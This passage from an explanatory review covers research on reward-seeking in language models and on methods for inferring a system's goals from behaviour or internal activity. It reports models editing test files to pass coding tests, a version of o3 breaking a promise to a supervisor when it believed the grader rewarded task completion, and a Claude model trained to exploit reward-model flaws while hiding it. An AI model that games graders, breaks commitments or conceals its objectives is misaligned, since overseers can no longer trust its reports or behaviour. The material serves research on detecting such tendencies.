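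In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations proposed a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can compare explanations they had previously argued about only in words. Van der Weij's team tested it on several models and training pipelines.

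### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Theory can show when reward-seeking would spread, but not whether it has spread in a particular model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for it by changing what models believed about their graders. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition is broader than Turner's, because a reward-seeker need not tamper with anything or prefer reward to completing its task.

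The simplest test would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. One model wrote that it should choose what users want because graders would reward that. The researchers instead further trained the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, that treated a false claim as an established fact. The documents described what people and graders prefer but never how AI models behave, so the models could not copy behaviour described in them.

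Most of the claims concerned harmless choices in the programming language Python, such as whether to build a list with an explicit loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension, and whether to put text in single or double quotes. In early experiments, the documents covered only one party's preference, and the results were misleading. The researchers had taught one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law favoured comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must approve of the law and began to use comprehensions.

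To avoid this, they set two parties against each other and trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be the rate at which a model shows feature f after learning that the grader G wants it and the other party D wants its opposite. The gap for that feature is

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f),

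where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that behaviour follows the grader more than the other party, and zero means that exchanging the two preferences makes no difference. Using log-odds keeps the measure sensitive when a feature is already very common or very rare. For instance, a rise from 98% to 99.8% is only 1.8 percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by about ten.

### Does the test find the right master?

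The researchers first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, so they knew which party each version had learned to please. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured that party. In the version trained to please the grader, swapping the preferences of graders and users changed how often it used comprehensions by 81 percentage points.

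The version meant to please users gave a less clear result, leaning slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks when the two conflicted. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training to please users had been the least successful of the three, so Højmark and colleagues attribute the result to that version rather than to the test. That explanation is reasonable, but it still means the method recovered the planted loyalty in most cases but not all. These versions also learned their loyalties from a fairly small set of examples, which may have produced shallower preferences than long reinforcement learning would.

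Højmark and colleagues also tested models they had not trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned through reinforcement learning to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the researchers measured the gap in the use of comprehensions, averaged over the grader's conflicts with users, leadership and European law. The gap was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

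The cheating models seem to have learned something more general than the trick of editing test files. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so a habit of doing so would not explain why the models became more responsive to claims about which loops graders prefer. Redwood had also noticed that the gpt-oss-120b version adopted reward-seeking faster and expressed it more openly than the Kimi version, which is consistent with the sizes of the two changes.

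### How the gap grew in o3

The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. For each version, the researchers made 36 further models, one for each combination of three coding features, six pairs of parties and two directions of disagreement. They then tested these models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

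When the grader disagreed with someone else, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late versions. When two other parties disagreed, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed flat or changed much less. If the later models were simply better at absorbing documents, disagreements between other parties should have been affected as well. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations, including longer reasoning, and found that none accounted for the trend.

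The increase was clear on the short Python tasks and on a set of tasks that involved keeping a promise, but results were mixed on a set of ethical dilemmas and a set of longer programming exercises. The researchers don't know why. The models may have been less interested in graders in those settings or recalled the documents less often.

To find out whether the same tendency affected honesty, the researchers prepared two sets of documents about a conflict between telling the truth and finishing a task. In one set, the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set swaps these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

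| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

When the late version believed that the grader rewards finishing, it broke the promise about as often as it had before seeing any of the documents. Believing that the grader rewards honesty reduced its promise-breaking to 9%. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below the original rate, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more than the early version's on what it thought would be rewarded. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports for regulators, produced the same pattern.

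The 9% result comes closest to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. In that condition, the documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished, and the model usually gave up the task. But the model may also have had other reasons to favour honesty, and it made no attempt to influence the reward signal, so the experiment doesn't meet Turner's published conditions. It does show that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model's conduct depend heavily on its beliefs about reward, which goes further than one would expect from the original essay's emphasis on tidying robots.

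### How far the result extends

The evidence of a trend comes from one training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked as well on Olmo, since Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find a reliable recipe and warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

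Other evidence suggests that the o3 result is not specific to the invented documents. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's internal activity differed in training environments where cheating was easier. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is like switching off x₂ in the small formula and finding that w₂ mattered.

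Reward-seeking may also be limited to certain settings. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model often cheated on graded tasks, but, like the ordinary model, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet. It would do these things only when a prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. A single figure for how much a model seeks reward would hide this difference. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations.

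Low rates of cheating don't show that a model has stopped seeking reward. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. These results are encouraging for users, but a model that expects graders to penalise cheating has a reason not to cheat, whether or not it cares about the task. Developers who choose between finished models by their safety test results face the same problem, because a reward-seeker may do well on those tests too.

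### Reward as an end or as a means

The experiment does not show why a model follows its grader. A terminal reward-seeker values the grader's approval for its own sake. An instrumental reward-seeker wants approval as a way to get something else. For example, it might seek approval because it expects a low score to lead developers to change its goals. The definition Højmark and colleagues use covers both types, and both would break the promise if they believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.

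Turner's argument about the robot and its button applies mainly to terminal reward-seeking. A robot that cares about tidying has a reason to avoid becoming one that cares about reward. For the same reason, it could try to earn high rewards as long as its trainers might otherwise retrain it. Evidence that a model acts on its beliefs about reward is therefore compatible with Turner's view that the model doesn't ultimately value reward.

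The two motives would lead to different behaviour if a grader were still present but could no longer affect anything else the model cared about. The terminal reward-seeker would still seek the grader's approval, while the instrumental one would have no reason to. A model might also have neither motive, only a learned habit of matching whatever standard it associates with being checked. All three kinds of model would have given the same answer in the promise experiment.

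## How to infer an objective from behaviour

Terminal and instrumental reward-seekers can make the same choices. Researchers have studied this ambiguity for more than two decades in inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a system's behaviour to infer what reward it might be maximising. Even very simple behaviour fits many rewards.

### Many goals fit the same choices

In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy the best available. Take a game controller at a fork, where it can climb to a ledge or run on along the ground, and suppose that the game ends after either choice. The controller always runs on. If it is maximising a reward r, we can infer only that

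r(run) ≥ r(climb).

If an agent runs rather than climbs, rewards of 1 for running and 0 for climbing fit its behaviour, and so do 100 and 99. A reward of 0 for both also fits, because every policy is optimal when all of them earn the same reward. We could rule out this constant reward by requiring running to be strictly better. The remaining rewards would then all represent the same preference for running over climbing, but only because there is one choice to explain. In a full level, running right could be the best way to reach a coin, a wall or the end of the level, and each would be a different goal.

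An observer who can build new levels can tell such goals apart. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that experiments of this kind can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under the strong assumptions that the agent sees everything relevant, maximises its reward perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments.

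In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined what happens without the assumption of perfect maximisation. They treated a policy as the product of two unknowns: a reward, and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into actions. The controller at the fork then has at least three explanations:

| Planner | Reward | What the controller wants |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for running, 0 for climbing | To run |
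| Takes the action with the lowest reward | 0 for running, 1 for climbing | To climb, but it always chooses wrongly |
| Runs, whatever the reward | 0 for both | Nothing |

Watching the controller for longer won't help, because all three explanations predict that it will run every time.

It seems natural to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't solve the problem. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x. A planner and a reward together determine the policy, so

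K(policy) ≤ K(planner, reward) + c,

where c is a small constant. A planner that has the policy built in and ignores its reward takes little more code than the policy itself, so for another small constant c′,

K(built-in planner, zero reward) ≤ K(policy) + c′ ≤ K(true planner, true reward) + c + c′.

The explanation without a goal is never much more complicated than the true one, and it may be simpler. An explanation that reverses both the planner and the reward is also only a few symbols longer. Anyone who wants to infer a goal needs an assumption about the system's rationality from another source, such as knowledge of how engineers built it.

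### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes such an assumption and then measures how well a proposed goal predicts what a system does. This approach follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

In the paper's example, a mouse is between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be in either square, and the mouse can tell which. It moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The proposed utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

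A mouse that wants cheese may be good or bad at getting it, so the method considers every possible level of success. For each level, it finds the most random policy that does that well, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. In a single decision, these policies are a form of exponential weighting, although a larger β now means stronger pursuit instead of weaker:

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)).

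At β = 0, the mouse moves at random. The β that best predicts this mouse makes the probability of moving towards the cheese 0.8. The odds are then four to one, so e^(2β) = 4 and β = ln 2.

The last step compares this prediction with chance. The average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the mouse's moves is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50,

while a coin toss gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score for maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, β is infinite, the predictions are perfect, and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

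The score measures how much evidence each decision provides for the goal over pure chance. Suppose the first mouse makes eight of its ten moves towards the cheese. The model with β = ln 2 is about seven times as likely as a coin toss to produce that sequence. If the second mouse makes all ten of its moves towards the cheese, the factor is 1,024.

MEG gives a constant utility a score of 0 because it predicts behaviour no better than chance, even though it makes every policy optimal. A utility that the system's decisions can't affect also scores 0. Doubling a utility doesn't change its score, because halving β cancels it out. Doubling does change the score in a cruder method that fixes β at 1. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, that method gives an average log probability of −0.13 with U and −0.018 with 2U, although the two utilities express the same preference.

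Multiplying the utility by −1 doesn't change the score either, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues consider this reasonable if the aim is to measure how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They add that systems that do worse than chance could be given a negative score. That would distinguish seeking from avoiding, but it would not answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because a mouse that wants cheese and always chooses wrongly would get the same negative score as one that dislikes cheese.

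The choice of test levels also affects whether the score distinguishes a coin-seeker from a right-runner. If the coin at the fork is always on the ledge, the coin-seeker always gets it and the right-runner never does, so both score 0.69 for the goal of getting the coin. If the coin is on the ledge in half the levels and on the ground in the other half, the coin-seeker still scores 0.69, but the right-runner gets the coin only half the time, so its best β and its score are both 0.

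When the goal is unknown, one can search for the utility with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid with a cliff and a gusty wind, computing the best policies for reaching goal areas of one to four squares. The score for the actual reward fell as the area grew, because success at an easier goal is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing it. But the best score over all the utilities stayed high, because each policy headed for the nearest goal squares and so seemed strongly directed at those squares alone. A narrower goal therefore predicted the behaviour better than the reward from which the policies had been computed.

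The measure can't distinguish an end from a means either. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's decisions affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the system scores at least as high for some goal about that step as for any goal about the outcome. For example, suppose a video recommender can affect subscriptions only through viewing time. Even if it pursues subscriptions, it will score at least as high for some goal about viewing time.

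The score also depends on which variables the investigator measures. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility over its own actions, so measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it writes would be pointless. If the investigator leaves out the variable that the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues described a system either as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which has a utility function and takes the best action except for a small share of the time, when it acts at random. They gave simpler utility functions a higher prior probability, then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system was an agent.

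MEG compares a goal only with chance, so it can't distinguish a mouse that pursues cheese from one with a reflex to turn towards the smell. Orseau's method includes the reflex as a rival explanation. With only two squares, the reflex is about as easy to describe as the goal, so the mouse's behaviour gives little reason to prefer either explanation. In a large collection of mazes, a full list of reflexes might become very long, while the goal would still take few words to describe. But *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds.

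Xu and Rivera proposed a measure that doesn't require a particular goal. It is the probability that optimising for a random reward produces a given policy, divided by the probability of picking that policy at random. The mouse has four policies: always go left, always go right, seek the cheese or avoid it. Each has a one in four chance of being picked at random. If the random rewards depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, optimising for them produces seeking half the time and avoiding half the time, so the ratio is 2 for each of those policies and 0 for the other two.

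Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to tell optimised policies from random ones in randomly generated decision problems. The most useful clue was that random policies stayed where they were more often. A clue like this may show that a policy has some goal, but it does little to identify which one.

### Better than a random alternative

Neuroscientists also compare systems with random alternatives to judge whether a nerve cell is well suited to a task. *Genetic information and biological optimization* (Hledík, 2024) describes a statistical test for this, which Hledík developed with Wiktor Młynarski and other colleagues. The test gives each possible configuration θ of the system a probability proportional to e^(βU(θ)), where U is the proposed utility. Here β describes how strongly the distribution over possible systems is weighted towards those with higher utility, whereas in MEG it describes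 how reliably one system chooses better actions.

If β = 0, every configuration is equally likely, and the system does no better than chance. The test compares the probability of the observations at β = 0 with their probability at the best positive β. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the researchers simulate many systems with β = 0 and analyse them in the same way. If the measurements are precise, they can simply check whether the observed system has a higher utility than 95% of random ones.

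The researchers applied the shortcut to 250 cells in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. Each cell has a receptive field, the pattern of light and dark that it responds to most. The proposed utility was sparseness, which is high if a cell barely responds to most natural images and responds strongly to a few. The researchers generated a million random patterns for comparison, and 204 of the 250 cells passed. On a scale where 0 is the average for random patterns and 1 is the best possible, the cells as a group reached 0.69.

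The result depends heavily on the utility. A group of 117 rat retinal cells reached 0.85 for predictive coding, which means signalling how the present light differs from what the recent past would predict. The estimate of β was negative for conveying as much as possible about the light at each instant, so the same cells did worse at this than random ones would.

It also depends on what counts as random. In one demonstration, three imaginary researchers describe the same model neuron with different sets of parameters, and each treats all values of their own parameters as equally likely. They estimate β as 3.5, 4.6 and 8.3 from the same data. Hledík also warns that a more flexible utility makes it easier to claim that a system is optimal. In a study of the worm *C. elegans*, the positions of neurons connected to muscles reached 0.93 for keeping those connections short, but the researchers had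 used the same positions to estimate how steeply the penalty for a connection rises with its length.

A system can pass this test without having been selected for the utility. A right-runner, for example, is among the 30 of the 1,000 game controllers with a perfect coin score, so it is in the top 3% and passes at the usual 5% threshold. It would pass whether a search had selected it for touching coins, a search had selected it for touching the wall beside them, or a programmer had written "press right" by hand. Passing is evidence only against the hypothesis that someone drew the controller at random from the 1,000.

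It is also possible to overlook selection that did happen. If most of the networks ran right to begin with, one that runs right would not stand out, even if a search had selected it for its coin score. In biology, a high score is better evidence of selection, because natural selection is known to act on living things and few other processes produce such well-adapted organs. Hledík calls natural selection the ultimate justification for theories that predict optimal traits. With software, engineers can often check the training records or change the score and retrain.

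### Cases where the candidates disagree

A system can easily outperform a random one, so a more informative test is to compare its behaviour with what other plausible explanations predict, in situations where those predictions differ. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) applies this test to transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

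In the main task, a model must guess a hidden answer. It can first buy clues from several tools, and the prompt gives each tool's reliability and cost. A correct guess earns less the more the model has spent. One candidate explanation is that the model plans ahead through all the clues it might buy, which is the optimal method. Another is that it uses a rule called the one-step knowledge gradient, which buys a clue only if that clue would be worth its cost on its own.

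These two candidates often agree, but they can differ. Suppose the answer is A with probability 0.7 and otherwise B, and each clue is right 65% of the time. One clue pointing to B lowers the probability of A to about 56%, so A is still the better guess. Since a single clue can never change the guess, the one-step rule answers A immediately. Two clues pointing to B would lower the probability of A to about 40%, so the planner would switch to B. Using two clues raises the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 74%, so the planner starts buying if clues are cheap enough. Whether a model buys the first clue therefore separates the two candidates here, but it would not in a task where the first clue is decisive.

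Wu and colleagues measure how far apart two policies are using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities that the policies give to each action. It runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never take the same action. They average it over a set of test histories, each a record of the clues and actions so far. Ordinary runs may rarely reach the points where candidates disagree, so the researchers searched for histories that do and fixed the set before looking at the trained model.

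Let d be the average distance, and suppose that every pair of candidates is at least Δ apart. If the model is within ε of candidate k, the triangle inequality implies for any other candidate j that

Δ ≤ d(k, j) ≤ d(k, model) + d(model, j) ≤ ε + d(model, j).

If the candidates are at least Δ apart and the model is within ε of candidate k, the model is at least Δ − ε from every other candidate, so k is the single closest candidate if Δ > 2ε. For instance, if Δ is 0.3 and ε is 0.1, the model is at least 0.2 from all the others. If each measured distance may be wrong by up to ζ, k is still certain to have the smallest measured distance if Δ > 2ε + 2ζ.

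Wu and colleagues compared their models with four candidates: the optimal planner, the one-step knowledge gradient, a rule that reduces uncertainty as much as possible in one step, and a plan that ignores the content of the clues. Models rewarded only for the final result were closest to the optimal planner. Models rewarded at each step for immediate progress were closest to the one-step knowledge gradient. When the researchers changed the step-by-step reward so that the same actions stayed optimal overall, the models were closest to the planner again.

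They also varied how much credit each action received for later progress, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the lowest setting, the one-step rule's actions earned the most reward, and at the highest, the planner's did. As the credit increased, the trained models shifted from acting like the one-step rule to acting like the planner. The crossover came between 0.5 and 0.7, the same range in which the best actions under the reward changed. This is stronger evidence than a single match would be, because the models' behaviour followed a deliberate change in what training rewarded.

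The pattern also held when Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on plain-language descriptions of the tools and tested it with new wording. When they shuffled the descriptions between tools, the model did badly and was far from both main candidates. One candidate is always the closest, so the distance matters as well as the ranking.

Wu and colleagues caution that the method finds the closest policy on a list but does not identify a unique internal algorithm. Different computations can lead to the same choices, and the true explanation may not be on the list. The experiment that gave copies of o3 opposite beliefs about its grader and other parties also created cases where the candidate explanations disagree, but it has the same limit.

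### Judging actions against the system's own map

Judged by behaviour alone, a system can also seem to lack a goal when it only lacks knowledge or skill. Arghal and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI language model. They told the model to reach a goal square in a grid with walls. It saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time.

The model did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls. When the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, its performance didn't change significantly. It also reliably fetched a key when a locked door blocked the way. But when they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another version, where two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected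 the key about two-thirds of the time. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

To find out what the model had registered about a grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70% of the time, and it usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the map decoded by the probe. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

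Some of the model's mistakes could plausibly be correct moves on a slightly wrong map, but the share explained this way is hard to interpret without knowing how often such a map would excuse a mistake by chance, since there are only four possible moves. The model's moves matched the real grid more often than the decoded one, at about 87% compared with 82.5%. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal made the decoded maps account for more moves than the real grid did, but it also makes more moves count as optimal.

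They also found traces of plans. Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time after the model had reasoned in writing, up from 42% before. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted the first five moves correctly in about 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

A probe can show that information is present in the network without showing that the model uses it. To test for use, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing activity in one layer, at the places where the probes had read the map, had no effect. It is therefore unproven that the decoded maps influence the model's moves.

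### An audit with a known answer

It is hard to tell whether a method for finding a model's goals works, because nobody knows the true goals of most trained models. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and had other teams look for it.

They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models. One supposed flaw was that reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these flaws, leaving out the other five, and not to reveal what it was doing.

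A model trained in this way also began to exploit the five flaws that this later training had left out. In another test, it read a news article about a newly discovered flaw and then answered an unrelated question. It tended to exploit the new flaw, and it did so more than it followed preferences that an article attributed to other parties, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain these results, so the researchers concluded that the model had the general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models favour.

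Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. They had to explain an odd behaviour, such as ending a poem with verses about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and the fourth could only send it prompts.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | How it found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters and data | 1.5 | Internal features |
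| 2 | Parameters and data | 31 | Odd behaviours, prefilled answers and internal features |
| 3 | Parameters and data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Prefilled answers, then a search of the data |
| 4 | Prompts only | More than 70 | It didn't |

The first two teams used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler features. A researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and looked at which features became active. One of these features was also active on the invented documents, which led the researcher to them. Team 3 wrote the beginning of an answer, as if the model were privately noting what not to mention, and let the model continue. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and a study from Oxford, which gave the team terms to search for in the data.

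Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours that came from the objective. It couldn't rule out that the developers had trained each odd behaviour directly. The training data could have ruled this out in many cases, because it looked like normal conversation and didn't contain examples of every odd behaviour. A system's training history can therefore help decide between explanations that fit its behaviour, though one team's failure doesn't prove that prompts alone are never enough.

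Team 1's quick success also doesn't show that sparse autoencoders were necessary. Marks and colleagues later used a small public model to search the training data by meaning for the same sentence, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. This simple search didn't use the audited model at all, so it couldn't have drawn on that model's hidden knowledge. The features did have an advantage when the researchers started from an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unnecessary chocolate, instead of a description of it, because the search usually failed in those cases.

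All three successful teams solved the problem by finding documents that described the supposed flaws. These made up only one in 10,000 documents in the main collection of training text, but each explicitly described what the model had learned about reward models. If a model's objective came from ordinary training, there might be no such document to find.
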